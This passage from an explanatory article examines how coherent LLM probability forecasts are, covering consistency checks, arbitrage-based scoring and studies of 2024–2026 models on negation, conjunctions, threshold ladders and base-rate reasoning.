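They collected more than 500 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction-market site, all with outcomes due between May and mid-August 2024. Of these, 242 passed a quality check. A second set came from news articles published in July and August 2024. Questions written from news reports tend to have the answer "yes", because the reports describe things that happened. To offset this, they had GPT-4o change one or two details in each question, so that a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China, for example, became one about a Ford upgrade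 in the United States. They then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look up the answers, with an error rate below 5% in their tests. This produced 2,621 questions, of which they used 1,000.

GPT-4o wrote the third set of questions from topic labels such as "Brazil" or "NBA", with all outcomes due by 2028. One is whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three consecutive years. Nobody could grade the answers when the paper appeared, so checking them required a test that doesn't depend on outcomes.

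GPT-4o then turned the base questions into groups of logically related ones. Some checks need only one base question, such as the check that pairs a question with its negation. Others combine two, and random combinations can be absurd. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030 if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40% by 2040. To avoid such questions, a model rated up to 2,000 combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 highest-rated for each check.

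Each new question had to include all the conditions of the questions it came from, because the forecaster would see it without them. For example, a question about whether two laws will pass has to repeat the definition and deadline for each.

### Checking the questions themselves

Paleka and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check whether each question group had the intended logical structure, because a faulty group would make a consistent forecaster look inconsistent. Their paper includes the instructions for consequences, where one event has to imply another, and two of the examples in them involve thresholds.

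In one example, the first question defines an epidemic of meningococcal disease as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people over two weeks, and the second lowers the threshold to 10. Anything above 15 is also above 10, so the model should accept the pair. In the other example, the first question is whether at least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050, and the second is whether Asia will have at least 3 billion residents. The model should reject this pair, because whether the first implies the second depends on the world's population in 2050. Under the instructions, the model should also reject pairs in which the second question is merely vaguer than the first.

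This filter was not perfect. Another example in the same instructions treats a computer's ability to receive emails as proof that it is connected to the internet, although an office network can deliver email without an internet connection. The group's members reviewed sample questions and used their comments to improve the instructions, but a model did the final checking. Any bad pair the model missed would count as the forecaster's mistake.

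### The ten checks

The full test has ten checks. In the table, *A*, *B* and *C* are events, and "*B* if *A*" means the probability of *B* given that *A* happens.

| Check | Questions | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | *A*; not *A* | The two add up to 1 |
| Paraphrase | *A* in two wordings | The two are equal |
| Consequence | *A*; *B*, which *A* implies | *A* is no more likely than *B* |
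| And | *A*; *B*; both | "Both" is no more likely than either event, and at least *A* + *B* − 1 |
| Or | *A*; *B*; at least one | "At least one" is no less likely than either event, and at most *A* + *B* |
| And-or | *A*; *B*; both; at least one | *A* + *B* = both + at least one |
| But | *A*; *B* without *A*; at least one | At least one = *A* + (*B* without *A*) |
| Conditional | *A*; *B* if *A*; both | *A* × (*B* if *A*) = both |
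| Double conditional | *A*; *B* if *A*; *C* if *A* and *B*; all three | The first three multiplied together = all three |
| Expected evidence | *A*; *B*; *A* if *B*; *A* if not *B* | *A* = the average of the two conditional answers, weighted by the chances of *B* and not *B* |

The interval question for population thresholds is a special case of the "but" check. Let *A* be "at least 100,000 residents" and *B* be "at least 1,000". Then "*B* without *A*" means 1,000 to 99,999 residents, and "at least one of *A* and *B*" means at least 1,000. Metaculus's questions about the value of all cryptocurrencies had the same structure. Paleka and colleagues, however, built their "but" questions from pairs of related base questions, not from a series of thresholds.

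### Measuring a contradiction by the profit it allows

Fluri and colleagues measured a negation error by how far the probabilities of an event and its opposite were from adding up to 1. By that measure, answers of 50% and 60% are as bad as answers of 89% and 1%, since both totals are off by 10 points. But the second error is more serious, because an 89% chance means odds of about 8 to 1, while a 1% chance of the opposite implies odds of 99 to 1.

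Paleka and colleagues instead calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning from the inconsistency. With a bookmaker whose prices never change, the trader could repeat a winning bet forever, and even a tiny inconsistency would yield unlimited profit. They therefore imagined a market maker, a dealer who is always willing to trade but adjusts the price with each trade. Under the rule they chose, a trader who moves the price of an event from *q* to *r* gains

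$$\ln r - \ln q \quad\text{if it happens, and}\quad \ln(1-r) - \ln(1-q) \quad\text{if it does not.}$$

Either amount can be negative, in which case it is a loss. The unit is one dollar.

Suppose the forecaster gives probability *a* to an event and *b* to its complement. The trader moves the two prices to *r* and 1 − *r*, which are coherent. Adding the gains from both markets gives

$$G_{\text{yes}} = 2\ln r - \ln a - \ln(1-b)$$

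if the event happens, and

$$G_{\text{no}} = 2\ln(1-r) - \ln(1-a) - \ln b$$

if it does not. Raising *r* increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the trader's guaranteed profit is greatest when the two are equal. Call that profit *V*. Solving each equation for the new price gives

$$r = e^{V/2}\sqrt{a(1-b)}, \qquad 1-r = e^{V/2}\sqrt{(1-a)b}.$$

The left sides add up to 1, so the right sides must too. This gives the arbitrage score for negation:

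$$V = -2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

Paleka and colleagues mention a forecaster who gives a 50% chance that Trump will be elected president and a 70% chance that someone else will. Here *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.7, so the square roots are 0.387 and 0.592. Their sum is 0.979, which gives a score of about 0.043. The trader earns this profit by lowering the price of "Trump" from 50 to 39.6 cents and the price of "someone else" from 70 to 60.4 cents.

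| Winner | Gain on "Trump" | Gain on "someone else" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | −23.4 cents | +27.7 cents | +4.3 cents |
| Someone else | +19.0 cents | −14.7 cents | +4.3 cents |

If the two answers add up to 100%, the score is zero. Answers of 50% and 60% score about 0.010, while 89% and 1% score about 0.057, although the older measure gave both pairs the same score.

The same calculation works for the other checks, though most need a computer to find the best trade. Paleka and colleagues counted any score of 0.01 or more as a failure, about the score for forecasts of 50% and 60%. They also used the trader's coherent prices as corrected forecasts in a program called ArbitrageForecaster.

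### Allowing for random variation

Even a good forecaster may give 48% in one run and 50% in the next. The second score, which Paleka and colleagues call "frequentist", compares an inconsistency with the expected random error. They imagine a forecaster that simulates the future *n* times and reports the fraction of simulations in which the event happens. If the true probability is *p*, that fraction has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

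For negation, the score divides the discrepancy by a measure of its expected random error:

$$v = \frac{|a+b-1|}{\sqrt{a(1-a)+b(1-b)+0.001}}.$$

The small constant prevents division by zero when a forecaster answers 0% or 100%. Paleka and colleagues set *n* to 400 and allowed 2.58 standard deviations, which covers 99% of random errors. Since the square root of 1/400 is 0.05, the cut-off is 2.58 × 0.05, or 0.129. Answers of 50% and 59% score 0.128 and just pass, while 50% and 70% score 0.29 and fail.

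This tolerance is the same for every model, however much its answers vary. With 400 simulations, the imagined forecaster's answers would have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points when the true probability is 50%. FiveThirtyNine's answers about Jannik Sinner varied about seven times as much. A forecaster that variable would fail many checks even if its average answers were coherent. The failure rates therefore reflect both contradictions that persist over many runs and variation from one run to the next. Paleka and colleagues left estimating each model's own variation to future work.

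### Results for the models of 2024

Paleka and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. They ran several of these with and without instructions to reason before answering. Each check used 500 question groups for most models, but 50 for o1-preview because of its cost. The models had no search tools, and the researchers left testing FiveThirtyNine to future work. All of the tested models are now well behind the best available.

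The table shows how often three of the models failed each check, as measured by the arbitrage score. "Sites" means questions from Metaculus and Manifold. GPT-4o and o1-mini reasoned before answering, and GPT-4o mini did not.

| Check | o1-mini, sites | o1-mini, news | GPT-4o mini, news | GPT-4o, 2028 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 43% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 27% | 37% |
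| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 10% | 7% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 13% | 36% |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 38% | 46% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 75% | 58% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 88% | 66% |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 85% | 65% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 27% | 35% |

GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o failed the conditional check most often. o1-mini most often failed the "and-or" check on questions from the forecasting sites and the conditional check on news questions. The "but" check was among the three most frequently failed in every case.

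Reasoning before answering did not guarantee consistency on simple checks. On the news questions, o1-mini gave contradictory answers more often than GPT-4o mini on the negation and paraphrase checks, but less often on the conditional checks. Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with better consistency scores also tended to be more accurate, though the strength of this relationship varied greatly between checks.

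The consequence check is easier to pass by chance than the negation check, so its low failure rates are weaker evidence of consistency. A forecaster who answered every question with a random number between 0 and 1 would put a consequence pair in the right order half the time, but would pass the negation check less than a fifth of the time, because that check requires the two probabilities to sum to nearly 1. GPT-4o's failure rates of 7% for consequence and 49% for negation therefore do not show that it was seven times better at reasoning about consequence than about negation.

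Checks with more questions also give the trader more markets to profit from. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted for this, GPT-4o's failure rate on the 2028 questions fell from 65% to 54% for the double conditional and from 35% to 23% for expected evidence. Failure rates also vary with the choice of score. GPT-4o failed 89% of the double conditional checks and 81% of the "but" checks by the frequentist score, while its failure rate for negation hardly changed, at 50%. Both scores show that it has trouble with conditional and combined questions, but the exact percentages depend on the threshold the testers chose for failure.

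### How the checks score a tie

For the consequence check, let *x* be the answer for the more demanding event, such as at least 100,000 residents, and *y* the answer for at least 1,000. The frequentist score is

$$v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \le y,\\[4pt] \dfrac{x-y}{\sqrt{x(1-x)+y(1-y)+0.001}} & \text{if } x > y. \end{cases}$$

A forecaster who gives 35% for both thresholds scores zero. The arbitrage score is also zero, because equal probabilities lie on an edge of the triangle of coherent forecasts, where a trader cannot make a guaranteed profit.

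The checks miss some small reversals, in which a later deadline gets a lower probability than an earlier one. FiveThirtyNine gave a 35% chance of an Iranian nuclear weapon before 2030 and a 30% chance before 2040. This pair scores about 0.08, below the cut-off of 0.129, and its arbitrage score of about 0.003 also passes. That tolerance is reasonable for a single pair of noisy answers.

A tester can apply the "but" check to thresholds to detect the contradiction behind equal estimates. The earlier example, with 35% for each population threshold and 30% for the range between them, has a frequentist score of 0.37, almost three times the cut-off.

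A forecaster can also pass seven of the ten checks without reading the questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% every time satisfies negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. It also satisfies consequence, "and", "or" and "and-or", and fails only "but" and the two conditional checks. None of the ten measures how much an answer changes with the size of a threshold, though Paleka and colleagues suggest adding checks on ordered series of values, which they link to scope insensitivity.

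## How incoherent are the forecasts of 2026 models?

Models released in 2026 still give contradictory forecasts when each question goes to a separate session, though some do so far more than others. In the broadest comparison, published in September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on stock returns. Both companies have since released newer models.

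### Fourteen questions about one day's return

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 cases. In each case, they gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations, but not the company's name, and asked it to forecast the next trading day's return. Four ranges, or bins, covered every possible return: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above.

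Four bins yield 14 events, not counting the impossible event and the certain one: four single bins, six combinations of two, and four combinations of three. These include the complement of every event, three thresholds (at least −1, at least 0, at least 1), and the ranges between those thresholds. If a model gives two thresholds the same probability, its answer for the range between them can therefore reveal a contradiction, as the interval question does for a town's population.

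However, the ladder is much easier than one about a town's population. If the returns followed a bell curve centred on zero, the correct answers for its three rungs would be about 84%, 50% and 16%, and the prompt contains the data a model needs to work this out. For a town, the model often has to find the current population and the likely growth rate itself, and the thresholds may differ by a factor of a hundred.

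### Measuring incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit

The score in this study is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading at the model's probabilities, with a limit on the total size of the bets. In the notation of de Finetti's theorem, with a stake *s<sub>i</sub>* on event *i* at the price *p<sub>i</sub>* and an outcome *o<sub>i</sub>* of 1 or 0, the score is

$$L = \max_{\sum |s_i| \le 1}\ \min_{\text{outcomes}}\ \sum_i s_i\,(o_i - p_i).$$

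The minimum is the bettor's result under the worst outcome, and the maximum is taken over the stakes, to make that result as good as possible. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum under limits on other sums, can find the answer exactly. With four bins, there are only four outcomes to check.

In the earlier example from this study, the probabilities for two ranges of returns added up to 0.0334 less than the probability for both ranges combined. The limit on stakes lets the bettor trade only a third of a ticket on each of the three events, so the bettor keeps a third of the gap, or about 0.011.

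The score also has a meaning that involves no betting. It is the smallest adjustment that could make the answers coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any single answer. In the example, the smallest adjustment changes all three answers by the same amount:

| Return | Model's answer | Coherent answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | 0.4111 | +0.0111 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | 0.3944 | +0.0111 |
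| −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | 0.8056 | −0.0111 |

The corrected parts add up to the corrected whole, apart from rounding. Making the answers coherent requires changing at least one of them by 0.0111 or more, because three smaller changes could not close a gap of 0.0334.

The two meanings agree in general, and half of the proof is short. Suppose that changing every answer by at most *d* is enough to produce a coherent set, with probabilities *q<sub>i</sub>*. If those probabilities were correct, the bettor's average profit would be

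$$\sum_i s_i\,(q_i - p_i) \le d \sum_i |s_i| \le d.$$

A guaranteed profit cannot exceed the average profit, so it cannot exceed *d* either. Andrews and Sarkar then use the minimax theorem, a result from game theory, to show that a bettor who chooses the best stakes can always earn the smallest possible *d*.

On this scale, the town forecasts of 35% for at least 1,000 residents, 35% for at least 100,000 and 30% for the range in between would score 0.10.

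### How the models compared

GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, had the lowest average score, 0.0021. The smallest adjustment that would make its answers coherent averaged about 0.2 percentage points. The score was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in six. The model gave its answers to four decimal places, so rounding could produce a score of at most 0.00005. Random variation also explains little, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs.

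Mistral Small 3.2, from the French company Mistral, had the highest average score, 0.199, almost a hundred times as high. A model would get a score like that if it gave an event and its complement probabilities that added up to 140%.

The other 13 models scored between these two. They included five Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7) and three versions of GPT-5.6, so none of these eight was as coherent as GPT-OSS-120B, which came out in August 2025. Only four of the 105 pairs of models had scores too close to separate, so sampling error cannot explain most of the differences. At least four of the eight were clearly less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B, even if all four close pairs matched it with one of them.

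The ranking may partly reflect how much each model reasons before it answers, because each ran at its provider's default reasoning setting. Andrews and Sarkar have not shown that the order would stay the same with other prompts. They chose GPT-OSS-120B for most of their experiments because it looked unusually coherent in earlier trials on other data. Still, its lead over newer models is a reason not to assume that later models are more coherent.

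### Questions that link two stocks or several days

Scott Alexander's questions about Próspera were about two different years. To connect them, a forecaster has to consider combinations of outcomes, such as the town being small in 2027 and large in 2028. Andrews and Sarkar tested GPT-OSS-120B on such combinations, first with two stocks on the same day.

The model saw both stocks' past returns and answered 14 questions about each stock. It also answered 16 questions about pairs of bins, such as both stocks falling by more than one standard deviation. Including these 16 questions raised the average score by 0.0024, which is more than the model's score in the basic test. The model's answers about a single stock were also less coherent when the prompt included the other stock's returns.

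Some increase is unsurprising, because a larger set of questions gives a bettor more opportunities. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of equal size, each with eight questions, four of them about stock A's bins. In the "linked" sets, the other four questions combined one of stock A's bins with each of stock B's bins, so their probabilities had to add up to that bin's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, the four combinations each used a different bin of stock A, so none of stock A's bins had all the combinations needed for such a sum. The linked sets scored 0.0010 higher on average, and a similar comparison across two days found a difference of 0.0021. A linked set has one more equation to satisfy, and these differences show that the model's probabilities often violated it.

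The number of possible outcomes grows quickly with the length of the period. Four bins on each of four days allow 256 sequences. Andrews and Sarkar tried periods of two to four days, and at each length, questions about combinations of days added to the incoherence. Small changes in the prompt also affected coherence, sometimes for no obvious reason. The model's forecasts for the next day were more coherent when the prompt's introduction mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned the next two.

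### Irrelevant remarks and distant dates

In another experiment, Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B's answers significantly less coherent. Even remarks that the person had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70% had this effect. The largest increases in incoherence came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". Irrelevant details could make the incoherence score about ten times as high.

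A number in the prompt can cause incoherence by pulling every answer towards it. Suppose a model would otherwise give 34% to an event and 66% to its complement, and a remark mentioning 70% moves each answer a tenth of the way to that number. The answers become 37.6% and 66.4%, which add up to 104%. That pair would score 0.02, about ten times the model's usual average. This example only illustrates how the error could arise. If a user's optimism about a stock does contain real information, the model should raise its probability of a rise and lower its probability of a fall.

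Andrews and Sarkar also asked about dates too far ahead for anyone to grade the answers yet. The average score was 0.0080 for a trading day two years ahead, 0.0070 for five years and 0.0077 for ten, between three and four times the score for the next day. Distance may not be the reason, because the prompts for distant dates contained extra instructions, such as to assume that the stock would still be trading, and this model was sensitive to wording.

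These questions concern the return on a single day, which is likely to vary about as much ten years from now as two years from now. Long-range population forecasts are different because a town has much more time to grow in ten years than in two, so the probability that it reaches a given size should change. The results therefore show that incoherence can be measured for distant dates, but they do not test how well a model accounts for the passage of time.

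### An event and its opposite

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tested forecasts about more everyday situations. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam or a clothing shop planning to sell online, and asked models for the probabilities of success and failure in separate questions. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but their average sum was not 100% for any of the 16 models in the main comparison.

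| Model | Average total for success and failure |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | 116.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 113.1% |
| Mistral Large | 112.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 110.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 106.1% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 104.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% |

A total above 100% shows only that the probabilities for success and failure are too high together. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave on average about 57% to success and 56% to failure. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a total above 100% as optimism and a total below 100% as pessimism, but the total doesn't depend on which outcome gets the higher probability. A model that gives 90% to success and 30% to failure has the same total as one that gives 30% to success and 90% to failure.

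Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel in the averages. GPT-5.4's totals averaged 110%, but it gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, a total of only 92%. When a scenario stated the relevant probability, such as a 25% acceptance rate, the totals were exactly 100%. The models could evidently subtract from 100, but their answers did not add up when they had to estimate the probability themselves.

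Training appears to affect the direction of the error. Cho and Koshiyama compared models with and without post-training, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Post-training lowered the total in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 6 to 16 percentage points, and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. The comparison does not show which part of post-training caused these changes.

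OpenAI's GPT-5 did far better on complements in a different experiment. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) had it estimate how likely Donald Trump or Joe Biden was to win particular states, as 553 Americans had done before the 2020 presidential election. In each session, they gave the model one participant's age, sex, education and home state and told it to answer as if the result were unknown. Its probabilities for Trump and Biden winning the same state missed a total of 100% by an average of 0.004 percentage points, compared with about 25 points for the human participants.

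However, GPT-5 could see its previous seven answers. Each session began with six questions, one for each of the two candidates in three states. When the model reached the second candidate in a state, it could still see its answer for the first and subtract that number from 100. GPT-5.4, a later model, averaged 110% in OptimismBench, where each question was asked separately. This comparison weakens the case for treating GPT-5's result as evidence about separate sessions, though it doesn't prove that the visible answers made the difference, because the two tests also differ in subject. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites GPT-5's result as a sign that other models may be more coherent than the one it tests.

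GPT-5 was less consistent on conjunctions, which are events such as Trump winning both Ohio and Missouri. In 18.8% of cases, its answer for a conjunction was higher than its answer for one of the parts, which breaks the "and" rule. The human participants broke the rule in 58.5% of cases. GPT-5 may have broken it partly because its answers about single states were soon no longer in its context.

Many of these errors were probably small. GPT-5's average estimates of Trump's chances were about 91% in Missouri and 68% in Ohio. If Trump won Ohio, he would almost certainly also win Missouri, so the chance of winning both should be only slightly below 68%. An answer of 70% would break the rule but still be a fairly good estimate. In almost all of the model's violations, its estimate for both events together exceeded its estimate for only one of the two, which fits this explanation.

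### Answers that should follow an order

Cho and Koshiyama tested conjunctions too and found few errors. In English, Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rule in none of the comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 5%, and Mistral Large in 10%. The test had only ten sets of questions, so a rate of zero does not show that a model never makes this mistake.

A conjunction and one of its parts are nested events, like two population thresholds. But the extra condition is explicit in a question about a conjunction, while the population questions differ only in a number. A model could therefore give coherent probabilities for conjunctions and still barely change its estimate when the population threshold changes.

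The same five models did much worse when the evidence in a scenario grew stronger in steps and the probability should have risen or fallen steadily. Each series had four steps, and the English version contained 72 pairs of neighbouring steps. The models reversed the expected order in 28 to 33% of these pairs. For the three models that Cho and Koshiyama tested in ten languages, the rate ranged from 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Arabic to 47% for Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese. Random answers without ties would reverse half of the pairs.

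This is closer to a test of scope sensitivity, because it checks whether an answer moves when something important in the question changes. Cho and Koshiyama describe it as a test of coherence, but it isn't one, because the evidence changes from step to step while the event stays the same, and the rules of probability alone do not determine how a forecast should respond to new evidence. A bettor could not build a Dutch book from the reversals.

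The high rates are also hard to interpret because Cho and Koshiyama do not state whether equal answers at neighbouring steps count as reversals. If they do, the figures combine answers that moved in the wrong direction with answers that did not move. The English rates are very similar for five quite different models. This could be because the models share a weakness, or because some series lack the clear order that the test assumes.

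The closest match to the population case is a set of threshold ladders in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026). The study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B on questions about politics, business and the economy. It used ten ladders with six thresholds each, ten pairs of complements, and ten pairs of questions meant to describe the same event in different words. The prompt contained only the question and brief instructions, with no news articles or current figures.

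When each question had its own conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced contradictions in more than half of the groups. Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. Gemini also gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September and an 88% chance that it would not, a total of 123%.

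The results changed when the models answered the questions in the same conversation, with their earlier answers visible. Gemini contradicted itself in three of the 30 groups, and Gemma in only one. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting set of beliefs that connects separate conversations. The experiment is good evidence that the models can apply the rules, but weaker evidence about what they believe, because a model that can see its last answer only has to choose a number on the correct side of it.

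The rates for separate conversations probably overstate how serious the errors were. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, even one percentage point, as a contradiction and made no allowance for random variation between answers. A ladder of six thresholds contains 15 pairs, and one reversed pair made the whole ladder fail.

Some of the questions were also less closely related than the test required. In one pair, the first question was whether courts would "block" restrictions on postal ballots, and the second was whether they would "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% and 60% could both be reasonable, but the study lists them as a contradiction. Another pair was whether Elon Musk would be removed as Tesla's chief executive before 2027 and whether he would still hold the job on 1 January. If he resigned,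 the answer to both could be no.

The ladder scoring is too lenient to catch the fault that Alexander noticed. Filbry and colleagues counted a violation only when a more demanding threshold received a higher probability, so a model that answered 35% at all six thresholds would pass. Their thresholds are also much closer together than Alexander's two population thresholds, which differed by a factor of 100. One ladder ran from $80,000 to $120,000 for the price of Bitcoin, and another from 69 million to 72.5 million for attendance at baseball games. Only the ladder for falls in the S&P 500 share index, which ran from 5% to 20%, covered more than a factor of two.

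## Does the model work out the quantity it is asked about?

One possible reason a model gives the same probability at very different scales is that it never uses the threshold in the question in a calculation. FiveThirtyNine searched for news, listed reasons for and against the event, weighed them and wrote down a probability. The threshold could stop affecting the answer at any of these steps.

For both questions about Próspera, a model would probably search for the town's name and words such as "residents" or "growth", and so find many of the same articles. News of a new investor is a reason to expect growth, and news of a dispute with the Honduran government is a reason to doubt it. Both reasons apply whether the question is about 1,000 residents or 100,000, because they concern the direction of change, not its size. If the model weighs nearly the same reasons for each question, it will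 give nearly the same probability.

Alexander's observations in Astral Codex Ten fit this explanation. He reports that the program cited many interesting articles about the town's prospects but never worked out its current population or growth rate. This is one program's output on one subject, and it does not prove that the missing figures caused the matching answers.

### What a calculation would add

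A base rate is how often, or how fast, similar things have happened before. If Próspera had 400 residents in early 2024, the town would have to grow by about 36% a year to reach 1,000 in three years, and roughly quadruple every year to reach 100,000 in four. Alexander's guess of 1,200 residents by 2026 implies that the population triples in two years, and even at that pace the town would have only 3,600 people after four. A forecaster can distinguish the two questions before reading any news by checking how often small settlements have grown at each of these rates.

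The tester who had asked FiveThirtyNine about sprint records found a similar gap when he asked it whether nuclear power would be the largest source of US electricity in 2028. The program weighed articles for and against nuclear power and answered 15%. He then asked ChatGPT, but had it first estimate current nuclear generation, its share of the total, the capacity likely to open and close by 2028, and total generation in that year. ChatGPT answered 2%, which he still considered too high because a reactor takes about seven years to build and he knew of no new plants in planning. The two prompts also differed in other ways, and he reported one answer from each, so the comparison is only suggestive.

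He also asked whether the dollar would be worth at least 0.935 euros on any day in the following two weeks. The dollar was then worth about 0.90 euros, so it would have had to rise by almost 4%. FiveThirtyNine gave this a 65% chance, while the Metaculus crowd gave it 1%.

Some instructions for LLM forecasters still don't require a calculation. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* includes the prompt that the site's own bots used for yes-or-no questions in early 2026. The model has to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changed, a scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes", and then its probability. If nothing changed, Próspera would miss both thresholds, so the second step gives the same result at either scale. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly, which may lower both probabilities but doesn't indicate how far apart they should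 be. A capable model may look up the population and do the arithmetic anyway, and the best bot with this prompt finished 18th out of 173.

It is unclear how much calculating base rates explicitly improves accuracy. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in a survey after the autumn 2025 tournament, 40% of the 15 best prize-winning bots calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half of the winners. Among winners, the correlation between this practice and score was 0.38. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.02 among 41 bots in the spring. The two correlations are not directly comparable because the spring one was not limited to prize winners. Both surveys also examined so many traits that some would look important by chance.

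In Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers* (2026), one developer blames many of a bot's mistakes on "not having the latest specific relevant value" or on underestimating how much a quantity can vary. Another says the biggest improvement came from giving the model a base rate before any news and limiting how far its estimate could move from that rate. These opinions come from experience, and few of the developers could test one change at a time.

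There is better evidence that looking things up changes the forecasts of current models. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) compared eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with and without search. The 287 questions were about events after 1 July 2026, and the models could see only material published before that date. Search made all eight more accurate. The models that read the most pages generally improved the most, while Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question and improved less than average.

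By contrast, in a small 2024 trial of FiveThirtyNine's prompt, the estimated probability that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 went from 18% to 20% when the tester removed the news articles. That difference could easily be random.

Many of Wang and colleagues' questions have thresholds, such as whether UK economic growth would exceed the previous quarter's 0.6%. Their results show that evidence affects the answers, but they measured accuracy, not how an answer changes when the threshold moves.

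### Answering a familiar question instead

Alexander's other suggestion was that the model answers a well-known question that resembles the one it received. He compared this to a riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate on him, he's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Chatbots have often given this answer even when the riddle has been changed so that it is wrong, for instance by stating that the surgeon is the boy's father.

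FiveThirtyNine seemed to do something similar when it discussed Biden's age in answer to the question about October 2025. Alexander first thought the program lacked the information that Biden had left the race. But when he changed the date to October 2029, its answer mentioned the withdrawal, although a second term would have ended by then anyway. The program could evidently find the fact, but didn't use it to answer the October 2025 question, where it was relevant.

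The two questions may instead have led to different searches, and out-of-date articles could mislead the program. When the tester who had asked about sprint records asked whether Kamala Harris would be the Democratic nominee, the program found articles from both before and after the convention and answered only 75%. Alexander's suggestion is therefore a conjecture supported by one striking example. If it is right about Próspera, the program was answering a question like "Will Próspera succeed?", for which 35% might be reasonable whatever number of residents the question specified.

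Related errors still occur. When Wang and colleagues traced the failures of the 2026 models, one recurring problem was that a model found correct evidence but applied it to the wrong case.

### Why separate sessions matter

A model asked about two thresholds in separate sessions answers each without access to its other answer, so nothing makes the two answers agree. In Metaculus's spring tournament, a new question opened every two hours and closed before the next one appeared.

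*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes how a forecaster can contradict itself by relying on different evidence in separate sessions. For example, it might give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, even though every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. It may have reasoned sensibly both times, but concentrated on the party's internal politics in one session and on the economy and the polls in the other.

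Yuan and colleagues also measured such contradictions in a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search. Like FiveThirtyNine, it had to list reasons for and against each event. On series of nested events, its answers to neighbouring questions were in the wrong order by an average of 1.9 percentage points, where ties and correctly ordered pairs count as zero.

When Filbry and colleagues showed models their earlier answers, most contradictions disappeared. The questions and models stayed the same, so showing the earlier answers is probably why. This is the most direct evidence that separate sessions contribute to incoherence.

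Separating the sessions does not explain scope insensitivity nearly as well. Two separate sessions have no particular reason to produce the same number, and a forecaster can answer either question sensibly without seeing the other. In Mellers's experiment on the Assad government, the superforecasters asked about six months gave a clearly higher probability than those asked about three, though neither group saw the other's question. A model that starts from the town's population and calculates the growth required could do the same in two separate sessions. Something else must therefore cause the mistake, although separate sessions remove a chance to notice it.

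### When the calculation and the answer disagree

A model can also do the calculation and then give a probability that doesn't match it. Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, describes a forecasting agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The question, posed in October 2025, was whether New York's mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. More than two million people ended up voting. The agent found that the primary had drawn 1.1 million ballots and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many as primaries. It multiplied the two and got 1.34 million, above the threshold, but then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a probability of 25%.

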